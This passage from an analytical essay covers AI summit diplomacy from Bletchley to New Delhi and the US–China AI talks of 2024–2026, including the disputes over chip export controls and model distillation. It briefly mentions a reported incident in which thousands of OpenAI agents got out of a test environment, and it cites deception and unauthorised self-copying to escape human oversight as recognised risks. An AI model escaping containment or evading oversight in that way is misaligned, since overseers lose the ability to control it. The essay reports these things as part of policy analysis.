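The shipping framework would have cost shipowners money, and the United States threatened other governments to stop it. The four AI summits held since 2023 have involved much smaller commitments. Each ended in voluntary statements that a government could sign and then ignore, or refuse without losing much. The United States refused to sign one in February 2025 but signed the next a year later, and differences between the two texts may partly explain why.

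### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Safety Summit (2023) issued a declaration on behalf of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study these risks together, develop their own policies for them and meet again in 2024. Each government could classify risks according to its own laws and circumstances, so the declaration did not require any of them to change anything. That made it easy for rivals to accept, but it was still an achievement that the United States and China described the danger in the same words.

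The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promise of the series. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU said they planned to work out when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and which capabilities would create such risks. Their examples included helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight through deception or unauthorised copying. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British co-hosts took credit for the commitment in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Outsiders could later check whether governments had produced the proposals, but they could check little else in these texts.

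China attended the AI Seoul Summit (2024), but its name is on neither the ministerial statement nor the shorter declaration that the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the day before. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, China abstained from the governments' commitments, while two Chinese companies signed a separate set for AI developers. The companies' signatures are only weak evidence that Beijing had little against the safety measures themselves, because a company that promises to assess its own models gives up less than a government that agrees to set thresholds with its rivals. China may also have disliked joining a group made up largely of American allies.

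Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but neither is on the Seoul ministerial list. A missing name can mean that a government objected, that its minister left early or that nobody asked it to sign, so an audience has much less to react to than when a government publicly refuses.

### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* points out that the organisers had replaced "safety" in the name with "action", by which they largely meant the adoption of AI. The summit's final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and a new platform for public-interest projects. The signatories praised the first two summits and said they "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. A commentary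 on eTrade for all said this wording "falls just short of ignoring" the commitments. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. The statement does not mention the thresholds promised in Seoul.

China signed, along with India, Japan and every member of the EU. The official list has 57 countries, counting the Vatican and counting Estonia once, although it appears twice. The United States and Britain are not on the list.

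The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said that the world needed international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangles it", according to VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. This is a serious argument, because a safety law can protect the large developers it was meant to restrain if they can afford the lawyers and testers it requires and smaller competitors cannot.

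This argument is weaker against the statement Vance declined to sign, which regulated nobody and listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities. His government more likely objected to the signatories' support for a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both at the United Nations, and to the language of inclusion, diversity and sustainability. Before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, had identified that language as a likely obstacle for the Trump administration.

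The British government gave different reasons. A spokesperson cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, and a minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain had refused to sign in order to side with the United States. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, so it can hardly have restricted British defence or intelligence work. Britain was therefore probably objecting that the text left out national security. If so, Britain wanted the statement to do more while the United States wanted it to do less, and no single change to the draft would have satisfied both.

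There are reasons to doubt that this was the whole British motive. eWeek notes that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had moved towards promoting innovation, and that his government's AI plan scarcely mentioned safety. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the United States had no interest in signing such a text and that Britain should then strongly consider declining as well. A year later, in New Delhi, Britain and the United States both signed a text that contained even less about governance. Because the two governments made the same choice at both summits, the American position probably influenced the British one, although no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

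Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are four other countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the Paris list. They may not have sent anyone with authority to sign, and no evidence suggests they used the American refusal as cover, as some governments seem to have done in the talks on biological weapons. But because the headlines were about the United States and Britain, these four did not have to explain themselves.

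### What the Paris drafts show

The drafts of the Paris summit statement do not support the idea that governments cut its safety language to win the American signature. Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January, and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the text as it stood on 7 February. The paragraph on safety is identical in both versions and in the final statement of 11 February. A sentence about governance in the 7 February version refers to a "mapping" of existing work, while the 30 January draft and the final text only take note of discussions elsewhere.

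Any cuts to the safety language must therefore have come before 30 January. The European Commission showed drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the European Union (2025), so work on the text had begun before Donald Trump took office on 20 January. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the drafts had become less ambitious in other areas, including human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance.

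The French hosts' own views explain the thin safety paragraph better than a wish to please Trump does. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. If the French had been trimming the text to please Trump, they would first have cut the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which stayed in the title.

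Inertia is enough to explain why France kept those words, though one might suspect that it wanted the United States to refuse. Transformer expected an American refusal to be a huge blow to the French organisers, because a summit looks less successful without the country that has most of the leading companies. It was also late to change the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all the EU's governments had approved the text by the evening of 6 February, with Italy reserving its position on the new platform. A substantial redraft would have meant asking them again.

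Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the leaked draft "a wasted opportunity". Critics blamed the statement and its hosts, but everyone who had signed in Seoul shared responsibility for the broken promise. The United States, Britain, France and India had said there that they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks ready for the Paris summit. The obvious dispute after the summit was between those who had signed the statement and those who had not, although neither group had insisted on the thresholds.

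### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it was the first in the series held in the Global South, and it prioritized questions about the real-world effects of AI that the safety summits had not. Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, support the summit's declaration, as do the EU and a United Nations agency for agricultural development (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

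The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance" or "human rights". The signatories came closest to the concerns of Bletchley when they said that a better understanding of "potential security aspects remains important".

| Summit | What governments agreed about dangerous AI | Countries, besides the EU | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
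| Bletchley, 2023 | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and governments will study the risks together | 28 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Governments plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | 27 | China, Russia |
| Paris, 2025 | Governments note the earlier commitments | 57 | United States, Britain, Russia |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Understanding the security aspects remains important | 87 | None of these |

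The table seems to show governments weakening the text to gain signatures, but the number of signatories would probably have grown anyway because the later summits were much larger. There is some direct evidence of weakening in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, describes parts of the declaration as apparently softened under outside pressure. It reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, as the "Trusted AI Commons". Any renaming happened by 10 February, because the new name appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of that date. The Council circulated the same wording again on 13 February, and the final text differs from it only in small corrections.

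Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), a news agency report, records that India delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures. Since the wording barely changed, the organisers must have spent the time persuading governments. The American signature surprised some observers. Common Dreams' *US opposes AI rules*, written while India was still collecting signatures, had predicted that the United States would not sign.

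Removing safety language probably did not win the Americans over, since the Paris statement contained very little of it and they still refused to sign. The larger difference is that the Paris signatories had endorsed international governance and a United Nations process, and the New Delhi signatories did not mention either. This fits what Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the New Delhi summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures.

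The United States also had reasons to please India, the host. It signed a separate AI declaration with India that week, and Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. The two summits differed in both host and text, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, the sequence looks like what Cameron and McCarty call haggling, and the United States may have got a text it liked better by refusing in Paris.

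### Cheap refusals and cheap signatures

The United States lost little by refusing to sign the Paris statement because the other countries did not need its consent. They published the text anyway, so nobody could accuse Washington of preventing an agreement. Signatories also received no benefits that other countries missed out on. When a text barely changes the status quo, what a government gains or loses by signing depends mostly on how its audiences react. Vance could win approval from Americans who distrust foreign regulation without giving up anything.

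A government that refuses a text because it is too weak has a harder time, because from outside its refusal looks much like that of a government that finds the text too strong. If Britain wanted more on national security in Paris, few people noticed, and Norris had to deny that his government was following the Americans. A government in this position may prefer to sign the weak statement and keep its objections to itself, which would help explain why so many signatories of the Seoul promise also signed the Paris text.

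A weak text makes agreement easy because each government can describe it in its own way. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to strengthening global AI governance. Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, and his government also endorsed the declaration. Neither side misrepresented the text, which does not mention global governance. If the negotiators had included even one sentence about it, they would have had to find out which governments would refuse.

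The result also leaves nobody to blame. By 2026 no summit had produced the thresholds promised in Seoul, but no government had vetoed them. A reporter in New Delhi could easily see that 87 countries had agreed, but would have had to compare the texts of several summits to see that the promise had disappeared. The researchers who studied European newspapers expected symbolic agreements of this kind. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the outcome as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a sign that the agenda suited AI companies, but she was criticising the whole exercise rather than any one government.

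Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said countries should build binding law on them. The Copenhagen Accord's voluntary pledges led to the Paris Agreement, but they contained specific targets that others could compare and ask countries to raise. The New Delhi declaration has no such targets, and the summits' commitments on dangerous AI have become vaguer since Seoul, which makes them harder to build on.

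### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations process began with a 2024 report in which an advisory board to the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended an international scientific panel on AI. In the Global Digital Compact that year, governments agreed to set up the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the signatories in Paris repeated the commitment. By the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly had confirmed 40 members of the panel. Guterres said the panel would work towards "science-led governance".

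Guterres argued for using the United Nations on grounds of fairness. In a speech that the United Nations published, he said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a division between "haves" and "have-nots". The host of a summit decides whom to invite and largely controls the draft, whereas every member of the United Nations has a seat in the General Assembly. But the General Assembly has many governments to satisfy, and the few that matter most for frontier AI can ignore its decisions.

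The panel cannot make any government stop or test a model, but it could help audiences judge refusals. If a government rejected a rule on testing before release because it said the tests could not detect the dangers in question, most voters and many foreign ministries could not tell whether this was true. A published assessment of the tests by the panel would make a false excuse more likely to draw blame and would protect a government whose objection was sound. This would work only if people trusted the panel to be independent, and governments that reject the process will probably say that it is not.

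The United Nations scheduled the Global Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. In March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that the New Delhi summit had produced principles but no means of enforcing them. It called for the Geneva meeting to turn those principles into shared standards with measurable indicators, and predicted a defining debate over whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or something in between.

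The American position on that question was the same after July as before it. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements that had to be managed very carefully, so he acknowledged some danger while rejecting an international authority.

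### Who should write the rules

The American case against global AI governance is partly that bureaucracies are not competent to run it. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under their control (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). He also told NBC News that every country would want to "chart their own AI destiny" because cultures, languages and traditions differ (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). This second argument is persuasive for AI in schools or courts, where a single global rule would fit badly, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims may live in a country that had no say over the model's release. The United States and the other governments at Bletchley had agreed that many AI risks are international by nature.

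The argument for local control also suits American companies. Kratsios urged countries to build their own AI systems on American technology, and Brookings describes a plan to export American chips, cloud services and models to them. A country that did this would write its own rules but depend on American suppliers. This commercial interest gives other governments a reason to discount the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

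Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios gives Vance too much credit, because the French had renamed the summit and written the thin safety paragraph before Vance spoke.

European leaders argue that AI cannot develop without binding rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in Paris. The Seoul promise supports this view, because it was voluntary and was dropped within nine months without anyone having to answer for it. However, France wrote the text that left it out, and every EU government approved that text. European governments were evidently more willing to support binding rules in general than to hold one another to a particular promise.

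Developing countries complain that they are asked to accept rules written by others, and the early summits gave them some grounds. The ten countries behind the Seoul leaders' declaration were all rich. Brazil, India, Kenya and several other developing countries took part at Bletchley, but Britain had designed the talks around frontier models, which few of them could build. A government whose citizens lack computing power and reliable electricity may reasonably care more about access to AI than about thresholds for models made elsewhere.

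The Seoul ministers, including those from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, addressed developing countries' concerns in their joint document without dropping the subject of severe risk. Developing countries also differ in what they want. According to The Daily Jagran, India prefers flexible governance adapted to local needs over strict, uniform international rules, which puts it closer to the United States than to the European Union on that point.

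### China's offers

China stayed out of the Seoul commitments but signed the Paris statement, which supported the United Nations process. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for wider cooperation and for countries to adopt open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. He offered to help developing countries build their own AI abilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but did not name the United States.

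Xi went further at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. He proposed an open-source AI community for its members and a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

China does not appear to have made these proposals in order to be refused, although they invite a comparison unflattering to the United States. Xi did not ask Washington to sign anything, and China would benefit if the countries he addressed accepted, because each new user of Chinese models adds to Chinese influence. On the Trivium China Podcast, a consultancy's programme, the hosts said that roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models, are built on Chinese ones.

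Open models pose a safety risk because once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies if somebody discovers a dangerous ability. A rule on testing before release would therefore matter even more for open models than for closed ones, and a Chinese offer to share models would be more reassuring if it came with such a rule.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but will not accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called on American laboratories to slow frontier development. The American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. The Trump administration said that it could not slow down because China would not, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily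 called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

Neither government had a draft agreement to consider, so no negotiation had failed, but each already had an explanation for why the other, or the other's companies, could not be trusted. Trivium thinks a major security incident could change China's approach to open models, and fears that Beijing would then close off access rather than share what had happened. That would be a hard test of Xi's offer, because the countries he invited to build on Chinese models would need the information most.

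## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for sharing information after an AI accident, though Trivium doubts that Beijing would share it. The same month, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing accused Americans of fearmongering. The talks therefore give some idea of how much such accusations hinder negotiations.

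### From Geneva to Miami

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the talks that year failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters, while the Chinese wanted to discuss AI more broadly. Seth Center, who led the American team, said that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not work for such a new and fluid subject. A Chinese participant might well give a different explanation.

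On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In his opening remarks, Xi criticized American controls on exports of advanced technology, saying that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences".

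The two governments held no more official talks on AI until 2026. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May of that year, he and Xi agreed to restart them, though sources differ on how firm the agreement was. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. By July the governments had announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Later that month five people told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington (AsiaOne, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*).

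In early September, two sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in talks in Beijing in the middle of the month. These would have been the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office. A Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). The Beijing meeting apparently never happened. Instead, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI, along with trade and investment, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had set up a dialogue on AI, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threatened national security.

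Trump met Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. After the summit, the two governments confirmed the dialogue, announced a communication channel for AI incidents and promised another exchange by November.

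On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that officials had been discussing safeguards at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce on it". According to IANS, he said each side had heard the other's perspective. Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, sources had already described the summit as a backdrop for such a meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way (myportal.gr, *Τραμπ*). Rubio expected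 leaders to discuss AI there, but they also had to settle promised tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### What each government announced

After such meetings each government usually publishes its own account, known as a readout. The table compares what the two sides said about AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | The two sides have set up an AI dialogue, and the United States has proposed a notification system | The two sides discussed "AI-related issues" |
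| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", an incident channel and another exchange by November | An AI dialogue, an incident channel and another round in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | The two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The accounts of the Washington summit differed mainly on the name of the dialogue. On 20 September Bessent had said it would be the "US-China AI dialogue", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Two days later Trump announced that his administration would call the technology "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The White House then said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree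 to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump wrote online that Xi "seemed to like" it.

The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China still described the dialogue as being about artificial intelligence. Beijing could have denied that Xi had agreed to any such thing and accused Washington of bad faith. Instead, it chose a polite formula that let each government keep its own name for the dialogue.

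The disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about American accounts of what Xi has accepted, which matters more for the Shenzhen meeting. The claim that he and Trump agreed on human involvement in military decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's remark in the Chinese account is about AI in general. Bessent may have been describing a separate agreement, or may have turned a general remark into a military promise.

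Bessent's wording also changed during the interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target. The last might require only that a general approve an attack, and machines could then make all the other decisions.

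Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Both governments could probably continue with such plans under the weakest of Bessent's versions, so they would have given up little by agreeing to it.

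Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he rejected globalist regulation and called AI "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and at the White House he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This may mean that he accepts a deal with Xi but not a role for an international body. He also said that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He did not explain what the guardrails were, so nobody can later accuse either government of breaking them.

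### Who caused the delays?

American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks dedicated to AI before Xi came to Washington. They wanted to set up a working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Instead, they got part of one day's meeting that was mostly about economic matters. The meeting came after "many delays", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

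Some of the delay probably came from how the Chinese side was organised. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, which makes it hard for Americans to know whom to negotiate with. In early September, one of Reuters' sources still did not know whether He Lifeng or a more senior official, Ding Xuexiang, would lead the Chinese team. Veterans of the earlier talks also wanted to be sure that the Chinese participants could negotiate rather than read out prepared remarks.

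Beijing also had reasons to hold back. China has long avoided bilateral negotiations on subjects where it thinks it is behind, and it worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. Chinese companies had released a series of impressive models since April, so China may have expected to negotiate from a stronger position later. *False Negotiations* describes this kind of stalling, but nobody has produced evidence that Beijing delayed for this reason.

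Some American remarks would have made a cautious Chinese official more cautious. At a public event in July, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue helps the United States see where Chinese AI is going. Without it, she said, Americans would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow quotes her at more length). Iklé listed gathering intelligence about the other side as one of the side effects of negotiation. A government that expects its rival to use talks for this purpose has good reason to send people who will keep to a script. American officials similarly accuse China of sending spies to informal meetings between academics and retired officials.

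The United States also contributed to the trouble. On 8 September, about a week before the expected meeting in Beijing, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Hopes for ambitious talks began to fade that day, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The timing looks deliberate, but the agencies may just have finished their work then. The accusation also can't explain the slow progress between May and early September, and the Treasury had already denied that any meeting was planned.

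No source shows that either government delayed so that the other would be blamed. A government with that aim would have announced that it was ready to talk, named a date and pointed out that the other side had not come. Neither seems to have done this. After the Treasury denied that there was a meeting, Washington could hardly accuse Beijing of missing it. Slow preparation, Chinese caution and mixed feelings in Washington are enough to explain the delays. To show that blame was also a motive, one would need internal messages about why the agencies chose 8 September or what Chinese officials hoped to gain by waiting.

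### The accusations

The American complaint about copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models or with permission. The agencies accused the six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing it without permission in "malicious campaigns". Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its model, Claude, to collect the conversations as training data.

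China called the agencies' accusation "groundless", but its commerce ministry also defended distillation as standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese laboratories. The ministry seems to have disputed whether the practice was wrong more than whether it had happened. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) explains that the governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to prove it to settle the dispute.

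The same overview describes the complaint about smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with helping send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and he has pleaded not guilty. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining such chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

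Fear of falling behind underlies both complaints. Bessent warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China officials meet in New York before Trump-Xi Summit*, and Trump has repeatedly said that whoever wins in AI wins. A government that believes this will be wary of any agreement that might slow it down, whatever its audience thinks.

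Beijing replies that the United States is suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". It also presents America as the danger. Chen Yixin, the head of Chinese intelligence, wrote in an essay published on 13 September that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. China has also worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, could serve as a weapon against it.

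### Amodei's slowdown and the chip controls

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, made the most explicit attempt to combine AI safety with the US–China rivalry in his essay of 12 September, which called for slower AI development. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He argued that America should slow China's progress by keeping its chip restrictions, blocking sales of chip-making equipment, and cracking down on distillation, smuggling and remote access to data centres.

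The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Officials in Beijing think the dangers are real. In September, when OpenAI disclosed that thousands of agents had got out of a test environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of an "extreme loss of control". Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, said models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. These warnings are close to Amodei's, so Beijing was more likely objecting to his proposals for dealing with China than to his warnings about AI.

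Amodei had a practical reason to want the chip controls, even though they look like the terms that negotiators in the early disarmament talks were suspected of adding to make the other side refuse. By one estimate, China has about one-seventh of America's computing power. If the United States stopped adding computing power while China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in a little under three years. Someone who fears a Chinese lead can therefore support an American slowdown only if something also holds China back. Amodei had also supported such controls for years, so he did not invent them to spoil this proposal.

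If both countries slow down equally, America keeps its seven-to-one lead, and if the controls also tighten, the lead grows. China would be giving up its chance to catch up in return for a promise of safety from the country that is ahead. A Chinese government could refuse that even if it had no interest in propaganda. Beijing also has a reason to distrust Amodei, because Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses of copying and would benefit commercially if they had fewer chips. That commercial interest does not show that he is insincere about the danger.

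Dropping the chip controls might not have saved the proposal. Trump also rejected it, and the controls can hardly have been his reason, since his own administration was tightening them. Chinese laboratories are pursuing superintelligence like their American rivals, so Beijing might have rejected a slowdown even without the controls. Because the proposal included them, Beijing could reject it as containment without having to say whether it would accept any slowdown.

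Amodei was also writing mainly for Americans, many of whom would never accept a slowdown that let China overtake them. The controls may have been his way of reassuring them. Putnam described this difficulty, in which the terms that win support at home are the ones a foreign government refuses. Because Amodei had no authority to offer China anything, his essay can't show how Beijing would respond to a real American offer.

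### What the governments' conditions are for

The two governments' demands are also unlikely to be jokers. The American chip controls predate the Geneva talks by about two years, so nobody designed them to make those talks fail. They have an obvious military purpose, and the administration has been willing to adjust them, licensing sales of Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, while withholding better ones. If it wanted the controls only to provoke a Chinese refusal, it would have little reason to license any chips.

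China has often asked the United States to ease its export controls on chips before it would talk about AI. It had a strong interest in getting the chips, so it did not set the condition just to have it refused. By September it no longer insisted. According to The Business Times, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. An adviser to the Chinese government explained that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the two subjects, now that Chinese laboratories have produced such good models. One would expect a country to drop a bargaining demand when it has less need of the concession, but to keep a joker, a condition meant to be refused, for as long as the talks continued.

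Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. Even if he was right, Beijing may still have wanted the controls eased, because the H200 is not the chip it wants most and a country building its own industry can still want to buy the best foreign products in the meantime. Bessent also had an interest in making the controls look harmless to American business.

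Washington's demand about distillation is harder to assess. American companies lose money and part of their lead if rivals can copy their models cheaply, so they would want the practice to stop even if nobody were watching. However, they have not shown that every model on the agencies' list relied heavily on copying. The demand would start to look like a joker if American officials insisted on a public confession before discussing anything else, since Beijing could never give one and a confession would not protect any model. The officials did not insist on one in September, when they agreed to a dialogue twelve days after the agencies' accusation.

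An exchange would provide better evidence. Washington could offer to relax a particular control in return for something it can verify, such as outside tests of Chinese models before release. If Beijing refused the tests, its complaint about chips would look more like an excuse. If Washington would not name any concession for which it would relax the controls, the Chinese claim that safety is a pretext would be more plausible. Neither government has publicly offered such an exchange.

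### Agreements in spite of the accusations

Mutual blame did not prevent the two governments from reaching some agreements. Xi accepted the statement on nuclear weapons at the same meeting where he attacked the export controls. In 2026 the distillation accusations, the essay and the Chinese replies all came in the two weeks before the New York talks. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* appeared on the day of those talks, and an expert quoted in it was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles. Within a week the governments had also announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, though not the working group with authority to negotiate.

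The Shenzhen meeting came three days after the new American rules on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. But the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi told Trump they should constructively manage disagreements they could not resolve at once. He had been more confrontational in Lima two years earlier, when he brought up the chip controls himself. Beijing apparently left the complaints to its ministries so that the leaders could stay friendly.

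Bessent separated the subjects in much the same way, and evidently saw no contradiction between criticising China and claiming credit for an agreement with it. He told CNBC that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said the United States had to stay ahead.

These agreements are weak evidence about harder subjects because they require so few concessions. Neither side has to give up chips or delay a model to set up a telephone line. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, suggested that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. This conflict of interest would remain even if both governments negotiated in complete secrecy.

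Blame may still have narrowed the agenda. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought that the governments could discuss distillation and the use of AI in weapons at later meetings, once they trusted each other more. If so, the accusations have delayed talks on some of the subjects where an agreement would matter most. But it is also possible that the governments postponed these subjects because they disagree about them, and would have done so without the public accusations. Neither government has proposed a draft on testing or the pace of development, so nobody knows what either would accept.

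### When AI agents enter foreign systems

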